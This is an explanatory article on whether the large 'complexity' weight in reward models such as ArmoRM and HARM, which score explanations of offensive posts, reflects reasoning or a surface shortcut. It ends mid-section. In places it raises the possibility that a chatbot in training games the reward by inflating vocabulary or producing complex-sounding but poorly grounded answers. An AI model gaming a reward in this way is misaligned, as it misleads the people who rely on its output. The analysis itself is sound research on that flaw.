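# Text complexity in reward models: a sign of reasoning or a scoring shortcut

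## Reward models with named attributes, and what "complexity" measures

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores texts. The scores should predict which of two texts people would prefer. Developers use reward models to train chatbots. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers also use reward models to grade texts that people don't have time to read. Most reward models return only one number. A few first score the text on named attributes such as helpfulness, correctness or complexity, then combine those scores using weights learned from records of people's preferences. Anyone can look up the weights after training to see what the model rewards.

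*HARM* (Vecchi, Britto and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model of this kind that scores explanations of why a social-media post is offensive. After training, complexity had one of the largest weights, and the researchers suggest that it captures "deeper reasoning and nuance". That may be right, since an explanation that names a stereotype and shows how a joke depends on it plausibly needs harder words than one that calls the joke rude. But a model could arrive at the same weight by rewarding long words, and then a writer (or a chatbot in training) could raise the score just by using more of them. To tell good judgement from a shortcut, we first need to know what "complexity" measures, and the papers behind this weight use the word for at least three different quantities.

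### How a reward model learns from comparisons

The usual training data are comparisons. A person sees two answers to the same request and picks one. To turn picks into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

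Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that a person would pick A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. The probability rises to about 95% if the difference is 3, and it is 50% if the scores are equal.

Training adjusts the model to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by minimising −log P over all the pairs. If the model gives A a 0.73 probability of being picked, the loss is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if they picked B. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. It also contains nothing about why a person picked one answer over the other. If people usually pick the longer answer, a model that scores length will do well on the training data, whatever people's reasons were.

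### ArmoRM, the model underneath

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) presents ArmoRM (Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model), a reward model meant to let a person audit it for this sort of fault. The paper gives the example of a model whose score comes 40% from helpfulness and 60% from length. An auditor who saw that breakdown would notice the problem and could reduce the length share to zero. HARM takes its attribute scores from ArmoRM. Researchers still study ArmoRM, and *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining the insides of reward models, uses it as one of two test cases.

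ArmoRM starts from Llama-3 8B, a language model from Meta. The model takes the request and the answer together as input, and its last layer produces a long list of numbers at the final token (a token is a word or piece of a word). A single linear layer turns that list into 19 attribute scores, each a weighted sum of the same numbers. Wang and colleagues fitted this layer to ratings from eight datasets, all rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and left the language model unchanged. No dataset had ratings for all 19 attributes, so for each example they fitted only the attributes it had. They also kept near-duplicate attributes separate, such as the two helpfulness scores, because human annotators supplied one set of ratings and GPT-4 the other, under different instructions.

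An attribute score is therefore a predicted rating. ArmoRM's main complexity score estimates the rating an annotator on one project would have given, and it is an extrapolation for texts unlike those the annotators saw.

A second small network, the gate, then sets the weights. It takes only the request as input and outputs 19 non-negative weights that sum to 1. Wang and colleagues argue that fixed weights would be too rigid, because safety should count for a lot when a request invites a dangerous answer and for little when it is a maths problem. If the gate gave 0.6 to correctness, 0.3 to helpfulness and 0.1 to complexity for a science question, an answer with scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 would get 0.48 + 0.21 + 0.05 = 0.74. If a rewrite raised only the complexity score, to 0.9, the total would be 0.78.

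A gain of 0.04 from one attribute with a tenth of the weight could decide a comparison, because ArmoRM's scores are on a small scale. *reward-lens* reports average gaps of 0.02 to 0.10 between the better and the worse answer in its test pairs. When Wang and colleagues trained the gate with the Bradley-Terry formula on ten preference datasets, they multiplied the scores by an adjustable factor that started at 100. At that starting value, a gap of 0.04 becomes 4, which gives a predicted preference of 98% for the higher-scoring answer.

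ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences, compared with 83.6 for the single-score reward model it was built from. But good accuracy on the benchmark doesn't show that each weight is right.

Because the weights cannot be negative, the gate can shrink the influence of a complexity score but has no way to count it against an answer. Wang and colleagues ran into the same constraint with length. Most of their attribute scores rose and fell with verbosity, and a sum with no negative weights would inherit the bias. So before the gate does its work they subtract a share of the verbosity score v from each attribute score:

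s′ = s − λv

Each attribute has its own λ, chosen so that the corrected score s′ has zero Spearman correlation with the verbosity score. Spearman correlation compares how two scores rank the same texts. The calibration texts come from UltraFeedback, a large set of chatbot answers rated by GPT-4.

The correction has limits. The v in it is a predicted rating, and the annotators who supplied the original ratings judged wordiness against what the request called for, so two answers of equal length could get different ratings. A zero correlation across UltraFeedback also does not guarantee a zero correlation in other text, such as short explanations of offensive posts. There is no equivalent step for complexity. Anyone who extracts ArmoRM's 19 scores to reweight them has to choose between raw and corrected scores. The choice changes what a weight on complexity would mean, because the corrected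 score is high only when a text is more complex than its verbosity would predict.

### The annotators' rating

Two of ArmoRM's 19 scores, helpsteer-complexity and code-complexity, have complexity in their names. The HARM paper discusses them together under the heading of text complexity.

The helpsteer-complexity score comes from *HelpSteer* by Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023). (This is Zhilin Wang of the chip company NVIDIA, not Haoxiang Wang, ArmoRM's first author.) About 200 annotators in the United States rated 37,120 chatbot answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *ORBIT* (2026), a method for steering a language model's behaviour without retraining it, still uses HelpSteer as one of its tests, but steers only helpfulness, coherence and verbosity.

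The annotators' guidelines define complexity by the language a response uses. A simple response has vocabulary and sentence structure that children can understand, while a complex one has "sophisticated language with enhanced vocabulary" of the kind that highly educated adults or experts on the topic would use.

| Mark | Name | Description, in short |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Basic | Anyone with a working command of the language, children included, can follow it |
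| 1 | Simple | Fairly straightforward wording; may take some elementary or middle schooling |
| 2 | Intermediate | Someone with a high-school education can probably follow the vocabulary and sentences |
| 3 | Advanced | Fairly sophisticated terms; a university student of the subject could have written it, an average outsider could not |
| 4 | Expert | Technical vocabulary and elevated language, as a lawyer, scientist, engineer or doctor would write |

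Nearly all of this concerns wording. The top two marks also consider who could have written the text, which involves some knowledge of the subject, but an annotator would mostly have to infer that from the terminology. No mark depends on whether the answer is right, which is covered by the correctness attribute, or on whether its conclusions follow from its premises.

The same paper's introduction instead describes complexity as the response's "intellectual depth", which matters "because people tend to trust experts more". But the annotators followed the paper's instructions to rate language, and ArmoRM's score imitates their ratings.

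One of the examples given to the annotators shows how hard it is to separate technical vocabulary from reasoning. It asked for a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light. Two of the sample summaries earned full marks for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, but one got a 3 for complexity and the other a 2. The summary with the 3 says that screens and televisions release more blue light because they use liquid crystal displays. The other doesn't mention the displays. The first summary may have earned the extra mark for the technical term or for giving a cause where the other only lists facts, but the score doesn't show which.

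### The score for program code

The code-complexity score comes from a different source, *CodeUltraFeedback* (Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues, 2024), in which GPT-3.5-Turbo marked chatbots' answers to programming tasks from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including "code complexity and efficiency". Slow, resource-heavy code gets a 1, and code that follows best practices for speed and resource use gets a 5. In computer science, the complexity of a program is the time or memory it needs, so a high mark rewards *low* complexity in the technical sense. ArmoRM's label omits "efficiency", the only word that indicated which way the scale runs.

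Weyssow and colleagues rate the code's readability and the accompanying explanation on separate scales, and their complexity rubric does not cover prose. ArmoRM will still return a code-complexity score for an explanation of an offensive joke, because a linear layer returns a number for any input, but the number has no agreed meaning there. The score might correlate with something useful in the text, but its name is not evidence that it does.

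### Readability formulas

A readability formula estimates how hard a text is from things a computer can count. Belem, Glenn and colleagues (2025), in *Readability Reconsidered*, describe the typical one as a weighted sum of ratios, such as words per sentence or syllables per word. The best known is the Flesch-Kincaid grade, whose result is a US school grade. The US Navy devised it for technical material, and a few states later used such formulas to set readability requirements for documents like insurance policies. Belem and colleagues give it as

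grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

HelpSteer uses this formula as its automatic measure of complexity when comparing chatbots, and the HARM paper applies it and nine others to its explanations.

Here is a plain-language explanation of an offensive post: "The post says that women cannot drive. That is unfair, because it judges each woman by her sex and not by how she drives." It has 24 words, 2 sentences and 30 syllables. Its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 0.39 × 12 + 11.8 × 1.25 − 15.59, or 3.8, so a child in the third or fourth year of school could read it.

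The same point can be made in ornate words: "The post asserts that female motorists lack competence. This is inequitable, since it evaluates each individual according to her gender instead of demonstrated ability." This version also has 24 words and 2 sentences, but it has 51 syllables, 21 more than the first. Its grade is 0.39 × 12 + 11.8 × 2.125 − 15.59, or 14.2, which is well into university. The extra syllables raise the grade by ten years of schooling without adding any information.

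Joining the two plain sentences with a comma and an "and" also raises the grade, from 3.8 to 8.8. Whether the text is correct has no effect on the grade. Changing "by her sex" to "by her car" in the plain version makes the explanation nonsense, but the grade stays at 3.8 because both words have one syllable.

These texts are contrived, and a formula might still do a fair job on ordinary ones. Belem and colleagues tested this by comparing readability formulas, simple counts and several model-based measures with difficulty labels on five sets of English texts. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of texts and 0 when they agree and disagree equally often. Without ties, a tau of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs. The table gives the results for the Flesch-Kincaid grade, a count of difficult words, and a language model (Llama-3.3-70B)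 prompted to judge the level without examples.

| Texts | Flesch-Kincaid grade | Difficult words | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of scientific papers | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Literary and informational excerpts | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4's answers to "why" questions | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Human-curated answers to "why" questions | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| School science lessons | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

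(The human scale for the literary and informational excerpts runs from hard to easy, so the signs in that row are reversed here.)

The formula tracks difficulty only loosely, and counting difficult words works better on four of the five sets. On GPT-4's answers, even the total number of words does better than the formula, with a tau of 0.46. Belem and colleagues attribute this to length bias, since the answers that people placed at a higher level also tended to be longer. This makes it harder to treat length and complexity as separate. The labels also have weaknesses. For the science lessons they are the school year of the curriculum, and for the paper summaries they are the levels a science writer was aiming at, so only some of the rows compare a formula with readers' own judgements.

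Two of the researchers sorted the reasons that people had given for their ratings of 90 GPT-4 answers. Wording or terminology came up in 72 cases, the amount of detail and depth in 37, sentence structure in 34, the school level of the topic in 28 and the use of examples or analogies in 11. These proportions are rough, since the 90 answers came from a single dataset. The prominence of vocabulary partly supports the readability formulas, but people also took account of content, which a syllable count doesn't measure. Another result also suggests that content matters. A measure trained to judge how much expertise a text demands matched the human labels far better than one trained to judge readability, though the researchers suspect that the readability measure did badly because nearly all the texts were clear and so fell into the same class.

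### Surface complexity and reasoning depth

Surface complexity is the use of long words, long sentences and rare vocabulary, which formulas can measure. Reasoning depth is how far an explanation correctly identifies what is going on and why, whatever its wording. The plain and ornate explanations above differ greatly in surface complexity but not at all in reasoning depth. HelpSteer's rating mostly measures surface complexity, along with some apparent expertise. The code score measures neither surface complexity nor reasoning depth.

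Difficult wording and deeper content often occur together in ordinary writing, which makes it hard to tell which one a reward model is scoring. In the HelpSteer paper, Wang and colleagues trained a chatbot to produce answers at a requested level of each attribute. As they raised the requested complexity, the average Flesch-Kincaid grade rose only slightly, from 8.5 to 9.1, but the content changed more. Asked what gravity is, the chatbot talked about planets and tides at low complexity and brought in the curvature of spacetime at high complexity. The second answer used harder vocabulary and also explained gravity better, so a reward model that had learned to favor the vocabulary would still have picked the better answer.

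In the same paper, when the researchers left the correctness ratings out of training, the grade level of the chatbot's answers rose from 8.7 to 9.0, while its score on a test of factual accuracy fell from 0.561 to 0.547. Both changes are small, and the researchers did not vary wording on its own, but the result led them to warn of "complex-sounding" answers with a poor grounding in fact.

A large weight on complexity in a model like HARM has two natural interpretations. The depth reading is that complexity gets its weight because it tracks reasoning depth, since the explanations that best identify what is offensive, and why, also score high on complexity. The shortcut reading is that the model rewards surface complexity itself, regardless of the reasoning. Both readings predict similar scores for most explanations that people or chatbots write, but their predictions differ for the two sentences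 on women drivers. The ornate version should score about the same as the plain one if the depth reading is right, and higher if the shortcut reading is right.

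## A reward model for explanations of offensive posts that gives complexity a large weight

HARM (Hate-Aware Reward Model) learned its weights from pairs of explanations. Vecchi and colleagues ranked each pair by how much the language model behind each explanation knew about the post, rather than asking people to pick the better one. The weight on complexity therefore depends on how explanations by well-informed models differ from those by poorly informed ones, and they differ in more than the quality of their reasoning.

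The researchers built HARM because they suspected that general-purpose reward models penalise honest explanations. Explaining why a joke is racist usually requires stating the stereotype behind it, and a reward model that scores safe language highly may give that explanation a low score. They wanted HARM to score explanatory fidelity instead, meaning how accurately an explanation describes what is offensive in a post and why.

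### Three tiers of explanations

The posts come from the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), which Maarten Sap and colleagues published in 2020. It contains 44,671 posts from Twitter, Reddit, Gab and extremist forums. Crowd workers marked how offensive each post was and which group it targeted, and described the stereotype it implied in their own words. Vecchi and colleagues kept the offensive posts that had a stereotype description and balanced them with randomly selected harmless ones, which left 30,899 posts.

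Four language models (Qwen3-14B, Phi-4, Falcon3-10B and Gemma-3-27B) then explained each post three times, with the same instructions but different background information each time. The instructions were to explain why the post is or isn't offensive, as concisely as possible without leaving out anything important.

- In tier 1, the model got the text of the post and nothing else.
- In tier 2, it also got a line stating whether the post is considered offensive.
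- In tier 3, it got that line plus the targeted group, the group's category (such as race or religion) and the stereotype.

The researchers had four models each write three explanations for each of 30,899 posts, which produced a dataset of 370,788 explanations called SBIC-Explain. They made the models always choose the most likely next word, so that chance would not add differences between the tiers.

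They then used a rule to turn the tiers into preferences. For an offensive post, tier 3 ranks above tier 2, and tier 2 above tier 1. A harmless post has no stereotype to report, so tiers 2 and 3 tie, and both rank above tier 1. HARM's training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss over these pairs, just as it would if people had made the choices. The rule ignores the texts themselves, so a clumsy or wrong tier 3 explanation still ranks above a good one from tier 1.

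### How HARM combines the scores

HARM keeps ArmoRM's 19 attribute scores but replaces the gate that Wang and colleagues designed with two "experts", one for offensive posts and one for harmless ones. Their weights depend on the explanation's 19 scores instead of on the request. If v is the list of scores, each expert computes

expert score = w · (σ(Gv) × v)

Here G is a 19-by-19 matrix, σ turns each entry of Gv into a number between 0 and 1 (the attribute's gate), and × multiplies attribute by attribute. The gates scale the attribute scores down, the scoring weights in w multiply the results, and the expert adds them up. Unlike the weights from ArmoRM's gate, the entries of w can be negative. The final score mixes the two experts:

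HARM score = β × (p₁ × harmless expert + p₂ × offensive expert)

The shares p₁ and p₂ sum to 1 and also depend on the 19 scores, while β only sets the scale.

Suppose an explanation has a complexity score of 0.6, and the offensive expert's gate for complexity is 0.5 and its scoring weight is 20. Complexity then adds 0.5 × 0.6 × 20 = 6 to that expert's score. If the expert's share is 0.8, complexity adds 4.8 to the total before scaling. But a higher complexity score would also change the gates on the other 18 attributes and the shares of the two experts, so no single number measures how much HARM rewards complexity.

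The reward model has 841 trainable parameters. In the main version, an extra loss term pushes the weight given to each expert towards SBIC's offensiveness ratings. Removing this term did not measurably change accuracy.

The researchers also trained a linear variant with one weight for each attribute. In that variant, the complexity weight directly gives the effect of complexity on the total, so raising the complexity score by 0.1 changes the total by 0.1 times the weight. However, the weights they discuss in the paper come from the two-expert model.

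### How well HARM recovers the tiers

Vecchi and colleagues measured how often each scoring method gave the higher-tier explanation the higher score. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Scoring method | Tier 2 over tier 1 | Tier 3 over tier 1 | Tier 3 over tier 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judges | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| URM | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| ArmoRM | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| HARM | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.79 |

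URM is another general-purpose reward model. The judges are the four models that wrote the explanations. The researchers prompted them to mark each explanation from 1 to 5. The judges' accuracy looks worse than it is because they often gave two explanations the same mark, and a tie counted as an error.

ArmoRM's 0.28 is far below chance. For offensive posts, it usually scored an explanation from a model given only the verdict above one that spelled out the stereotype. Always choosing the opposite of ArmoRM would get about 0.72 on these pairs, not far below HARM's 0.79. But HARM learned more than this reversal. When tier 3 explanations of offensive posts were compared with tier 1 explanations, HARM got 0.87, while reversing ArmoRM would get about 0.66.

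To find out why ArmoRM did so badly, the researchers rewrote some tier 3 explanations by hand to remove the stereotypes. ArmoRM's scores rose by 37% on average. In the four examples they print, the rewrites are also shorter and vaguer, so the stereotype wasn't the only thing that changed. The result is still consistent with ArmoRM's scores across tier 3 explanations, which had a correlation of 0.45 with an automatic rating of how inoffensive the text was and −0.40 with a rating of its negative sentiment.

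The simpler variants did nearly as well as HARM. In ten-fold cross-validation on the training data, average accuracy was 0.524 for ArmoRM, 0.749 for the linear variant and 0.804 for the two-expert model. A small neural network with 71,170 parameters reached 0.795. About four fifths of the gain over ArmoRM therefore came from giving each attribute one new weight.

Vecchi and colleagues also tried HARM on Civil Comments, a Google dataset of online comments with labels such as "insult" and "threat". HARM ranked tier 2 above tier 1 in 66% of pairs, compared with 53% for ArmoRM. The gap was wider for some labels, such as identity attacks (68% against 39%) and threats (60% against 33%). But Civil Comments has no record of stereotypes, so the researchers could not create a tier 3 and tested only the effect of knowing the label. The test was also limited to explanations written by Falcon3.

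These results are good evidence that ArmoRM's 19 scores contain enough information to sort explanations by tier, and that a few hundred new weights can extract it. They are weaker evidence about the quality of the explanations, because an explanation's tier describes the prompt used to generate it, not the explanation itself.

### The weights on complexity

To compare attributes, Vecchi and colleagues computed an "importance" for each one from three parts of the model: the input gates, the experts' scoring weights and the weights that set the experts' shares. They calculated these separately for the two experts, then averaged the gates and scoring weights into one measure and the share weights into another. They don't explain how they reduced the 19-by-19 gating matrices to one number per attribute. They show the values for their best model in a figure, and in the text they describe which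 attributes came out high or low without giving the numbers.

The HelpSteer scores for coherence, complexity and helpfulness had high weights in both experts, which the researchers take to reflect "the importance of coherence, clarity, and reasoning depth". They also call code-complexity prominent. The scores for safety, correctness and truthfulness had more weight in the offensive expert than in the harmless one. Overall quality, code style and the UltraFeedback helpfulness score had some of the lowest weights, which the researchers interpret as a sign that HARM does little to reward superficial fluency.

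Some of the weights are hard to reconcile with the attributes' names. The helpfulness score that imitates human annotators has one of the highest weights and the one that imitates GPT-4 has one of the lowest, so a need for "helpfulness" can't explain both.

HARM's weight on code-complexity is even harder to explain, since the explanations contain no programs. The same puzzle arose earlier with ArmoRM. Its download page, *ArmoRM Llama3 8B v0.1*, includes sample code that prints the three largest coefficients for an example. In a discussion on the same site, *Why is the code-complexity coefficient so high in the demo example?*, a user pointed out that code-complexity came first, at 0.199, although the example involved no code. Verbosity was next at −0.109, then instruction-following at 0.079. Someone replied that they had also seen the code-related scores used heavily in other domains, and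 called it an interesting research question. The code-complexity score apparently responds to something in ordinary prose that helps predict preferences, but nobody in the discussion could say what. If HARM's weight on code-complexity has the same source, it is not evidence about the depth of an explanation's reasoning.

Vecchi and colleagues acknowledge that HARM depends on ArmoRM and may inherit its biases, including what they call "stylistic heuristics". A preference for educated-sounding prose would be one such heuristic. They do not connect this warning to the complexity weight.

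### The readability argument

The researchers' case that the weight reflects reasoning depends on a comparison of readability. They applied ten formulas to the posts and to each tier of explanations. These are the averages for four of them:

| Measure | Posts | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 6.7 | 14.4 | 14.3 | 15.0 |
| Gunning fog index | 8.7 | 17.8 | 17.7 | 18.4 |
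| Flesch reading ease (lower is harder) | 73.0 | 29.3 | 29.2 | 25.1 |
| McAlpine EFLAW | 20.5 | 29.1 | 28.5 | 28.4 |

Vecchi and colleagues see a clear trend in which explanations are more complex than posts and tier 3 explanations are the most complex. They reason that better-informed explanations need more complex language and ideas, and that this is probably why the complexity scores have high weights.

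The large gap in the table, however, is between posts and explanations, which differ by nearly eight school grades. HARM's training compares two explanations of the same post, never a post with an explanation, so the post's simplicity can't give either explanation an advantage.

The differences between the tiers are small. Tier 2 is slightly easier to read than tier 1 on seven of the ten formulas, but HARM ranks tier 2 above tier 1 in 73% of pairs. Something other than surface complexity, as the formulas measure it, separates those two tiers. Tier 3 is harder than tier 1 on nine formulas, but only by about half a grade on Flesch-Kincaid. Tier 3 is the easiest of the three on the tenth, McAlpine EFLAW, which depends on sentence length and the number of short words.

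A reward model could still use a small average difference if it were consistent. If nearly every tier 3 explanation were half a grade harder than the tier 1 explanation of the same post, a model could sort most pairs by that difference alone. The averages don't show whether the difference is that consistent.

The argument from the formulas to the weights also has a gap, because the helpsteer-complexity score is a predicted human rating and could separate the tiers even where the formulas do not. Vecchi and colleagues don't report each tier's average complexity score. They also don't say whether they used ArmoRM's raw scores or the versions corrected for verbosity, which matters because the tiers differ in length.

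| Model that wrote the explanations | Average words, tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 | 161 | 137 | 124 |
| Gemma-3 | 144 | 123 | 136 |
| Phi-4 | 103 | 90 | 79 |
| Qwen3 | 68 | 62 | 61 |

Tier 3 explanations are shorter than tier 1 explanations for all four models, so HARM can't be ranking them higher just because they are long, which is a common worry about reward models. But it could be favoring short explanations, since a model that rewarded brevity would get many of these pairs right.

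### Verdicts and named groups

The most obvious difference between the tiers is that the model was given the verdict in tiers 2 and 3 but had to work it out in tier 1. Vecchi and colleagues print four posts with HARM's scores for all three tiers. In every case, the tier 1 explanation calls the post harmless, or nearly so, while the verdict in the SBIC record was "offensive". Such an explanation deserves a low score because it is incorrect, and a reward model could rank it below a correct one without measuring reasoning depth.

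Results on the harmless posts suggest that the verdict matters a good deal. SBIC has no free-text stereotype for these posts, so tier 3 gave the writer little beyond the verdict. HARM still ranked tier 3 above tier 1 in 87% of these pairs, as often as it did for offensive posts. The researchers also varied how much each kind of pair counted in training and estimated how much each setting influenced accuracy. The setting for tier 3 against tier 1 on harmless posts had the most influence, with an importance of 0.685, while the next largest had 0.106.

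HARM's two experts provide further evidence that ArmoRM's scores carry some information about which verdict an explanation gives. The share that goes to the offensive expert depends only on those 19 scores, and its correlation with SBIC's offensiveness ratings was 0.59 for tier 1, 0.78 for tier 2 and 0.82 for tier 3. Some of the correlation may come from the post, because ArmoRM reads the post and the explanation together. But the post is the same in every tier, so the rise from 0.59 to 0.78 must come from the explanations, and the verdict was the only thing the researchers had added to the tier 2 prompt.

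The other difference is that the tier 3 prompt included the targeted group and the stereotype. Inferring these is the hard part of explaining a veiled joke, and the tier 3 writer only had to put them into sentences. A tier 3 explanation can look more insightful than a tier 1 explanation because an SBIC annotator had already identified the group and the stereotype.

Vecchi and colleagues trained HARM on different pairs of tiers and tested each version on all three comparisons. They did this for another purpose, but the results help to separate the effect of the verdict from that of the stereotype.

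| Tiers in training | Tier 2 over tier 1 | Tier 3 over tier 1 | Tier 3 over tier 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.779 | 0.745 | 0.454 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.729 | 0.868 | 0.792 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.495 | 0.763 | 0.860 |
| All three | 0.689 | 0.849 | 0.808 |

(The second row matches the results for HARM given earlier, so that version apparently learned from tiers 1 and 3 alone.)

HARM seems to learn one signal from the verdict and another from the group and stereotype. The version trained on tiers 1 and 2 did well on those tiers but was slightly worse than chance at telling tier 3 from tier 2. The version trained on tiers 2 and 3 was excellent on that pair but at chance at telling tier 2 from tier 1. If the tiers were steps on a single scale of reasoning depth, each version should also have done fairly well on the pair it wasn't trained on.

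The researchers attribute the weaker results to the smaller contrast between neighbouring tiers, but this doesn't explain why a model would get 86% on one neighbouring pair and 50% on the other. A better objection is that only offensive posts have a ranking between tiers 2 and 3, so the version in the third row had no harmless posts to learn from. This may explain part of its failure on tier 2 against tier 1, but it can't explain the result in the first row, where the training included both kinds of post.

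Tier 3 explanations also resemble one another more. Vecchi and colleagues cut the explanations to about the same length and compressed them with gzip, which shrinks text more when it repeats the same phrases. For all four writers, the compression ratio rose with each tier, from 3.66 to 3.92 to 4.49 for Phi-4. Stock phrases may explain this. In the printed examples, several explanations from tiers 2 and 3 begin by calling the post "considered offensive", the prompt's wording, and those from tier 3 often go on to mention "harmful stereotypes" about the group. A small model could learn to recognise a formula like this without measuring how well the explanation reasons.

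This leads to a third reading of the complexity weight, besides the depth and shortcut readings, in which complexity is a stand-in for a feature that none of the 19 scores measures directly, such as naming the targeted group. An explanation that names a group and a stereotype tends to include words like "stereotype", "derogatory" and "generalization", which could raise its complexity score whether or not it makes sense. The half-grade rise in the readability score is about what such words would produce. Tier 3 explanations average 100 words, and writing "stereotype" instead of "joke" twice adds six syllables. If sentence length stays the same, just five extra syllables per hundred words raise the Flesch-Kincaid grade by 0.6.

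Naming the stereotype helps make an explanation of an offensive post faithful, so a reward model that responds to it is responding to something relevant. But an explanation can name a group and a stereotype and still be wrong about the post.

### What the annotators preferred

The rule behind the training pairs assumes that people find tier 3 explanations the most faithful and tier 1 explanations the least. To test this, Vecchi and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to rank the three explanations in 200 cases. Each case went to three workers, who saw the explanations in random order without knowing the tiers. The researchers then removed annotations from workers who seemed inattentive, for example because they finished faster than an average person could read the texts. This left 343 of the 600 annotations, from 26 workers, an average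 of fewer than two per case.

As expected, tier 3 had the best average rank (1.82, where 1 is best), followed by tier 2 (1.99) and tier 1 (2.18). The differences were statistically significant but modest. Tier 3 beat tier 1 in 61% of cases and tier 2 in 55%. The full order that the rule assumes for offensive posts (tier 3, then tier 2, then tier 1) appeared in 23% of all cases, compared with about 17% for random ranking.

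The results differ by type of post. The figures for HARM in this table come from the tenfold test on the training data, so they cover different cases.

| Comparison | Type of post | Annotators | HARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 2 over tier 1 | Offensive | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Tier 3 over tier 1 | Offensive | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Tier 3 over tier 2 | Offensive | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Tier 2 over tier 1 | Harmless | 0.64 | 0.80 |
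| Tier 3 over tier 1 | Harmless | 0.63 | 0.87 |

The annotators' choices support the researchers' main criticism of existing reward models. On offensive posts, annotators preferred the explanation written with access to the stereotype over the tier 2 explanation in 59% of cases, while ArmoRM did so in only 28%. But on the same posts, annotators had no preference between tiers 1 and 2, although the rule always ranks tier 2 higher.

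HARM follows the rule much more closely than people do. If it chose tier 3 over tier 1 in 87% of cases and the annotators did so in 61% of the same cases, the two agreed on between 48% and 74% of them. Vecchi and colleagues don't report the actual rate of agreement, so the accuracy of 0.87 shows that HARM recovers the tiers well, but not how well it predicts human judgement.

The instructions also described a faithful explanation as one that identifies the offensive content, such as a stereotype, a slur or a negative reference to a group, and makes clear why it offends. This definition is sensible, but an annotator who only checked whether each explanation mentioned a stereotype would often have ranked tier 3 first. The annotators didn't rate complexity and reasoning separately, so it's impossible to tell from their rankings which of the two they valued.

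The researchers describe the tier order as a noisy signal for investigating one failure of reward models, and say that larger studies with more varied annotators are needed. They note that explanations by language models may lack the nuance of those written by human moderators. They also warn that HARM may learn to reward whatever matches the norms of SBIC's annotators, and that nobody should treat it as an authority on what is offensive. So far they have used it only to score finished explanations, not to train a chatbot, where any flaw in its weights would matter more.

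### Twelve scored explanations

One of the four posts with printed scores asks why paracetamol tablets are white and answers that it is because they work. The joke has a second, racist meaning in which "white" refers to people. The tier 1 explanation misses this and treats the post as light wordplay about a drug. The tier 3 explanation correctly says that the joke relies on a stereotype about race and work.

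The tier 2 explanation came from a model that knew the post was offensive but not why. It guesses correctly that race is involved, then claims that the post describes people of African descent as white and mocks their "effectiveness". This makes little sense as an account of the joke. HARM gave it the highest score of the three:

| Explanation | ArmoRM | HARM |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1: misses the racist meaning | 0.140 | 15.7 |
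| Tier 2: alleges racism but garbles the joke | 0.045 | 31.1 |
| Tier 3: explains the joke correctly | 0.037 | 28.0 |

If HARM's weights on coherence and complexity rewarded sound reasoning, they should have raised the third explanation's score relative to the second's. Surface complexity doesn't clearly explain the result either, because the two explanations have similar Flesch-Kincaid grades. The second is at about grade 17 and the third at about 16 if the quoted joke counts as part of the sentence around it. Both are at about 13 if the question marks inside the joke end a sentence.

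The other three posts are jokes about a computer, a Harvard applicant and a pastor. HARM scored the tier 3 explanation highest for each, by a wide margin, and scored tier 2 below tier 1 for two of them. Across all four posts, the twelve scores fall into two groups. Five explanations score from 25.7 to 31.1, and all five attribute a demeaning stereotype about a racial or religious group to the post. The other seven score from 10.3 to 16.8, and most of them do not. The tier 2 explanation of the pastor joke comes closest, since it mentions a mild stereotype about clergy being out of touch, and it scores 11.6.

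Twelve explanations that the researchers chose as illustrations can't establish a rule, but the stand-in reading predicts this pattern. Unlike the depth reading, it also accounts for the muddled paracetamol explanation. If the stand-in reading is right, an explanation that alleged a racial stereotype would score well even if it misunderstood the post.

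## What a large learned weight can and cannot show

The stand-in reading fits HARM's printed examples, but a learned weight by itself is equally consistent with several readings. The fourth, the artefact reading, is that the weight results from the scale of the scores or correlations among them and reveals little about what the model rewards.

The examples below use invented numbers and ordinary linear regression, which chooses the weights that minimize the average squared error of its predictions. Here it predicts an explanation's appeal, meaning how strongly people favor it. Reward models learn from comparisons instead of direct measurements of appeal, but the same problems arise.

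### Units and spread

A weight depends on the units of the score it multiplies. A linear model that gave 2 points per mark on HelpSteer's 0-to-4 complexity scale would need a weight of 8 on ArmoRM's 0-to-1 scale, where one mark is 0.25. Halving all of an attribute's scores doubles the weight needed to make the same predictions.

Statisticians compare the influence of attributes by multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of its score, which measures how much the score typically varies. Suppose complexity has a weight of 20 and a standard deviation of 0.05, while safety has a weight of 8 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The standardised weights are 1 for complexity and 2 for safety, so safety has twice the influence even though its raw weight is less than half as large.

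When a model learns from pairs, a score's effect depends on how much the score differs within each pair. A score that varies widely from post to post but hardly differs between two explanations of the same post would do little to rank them.

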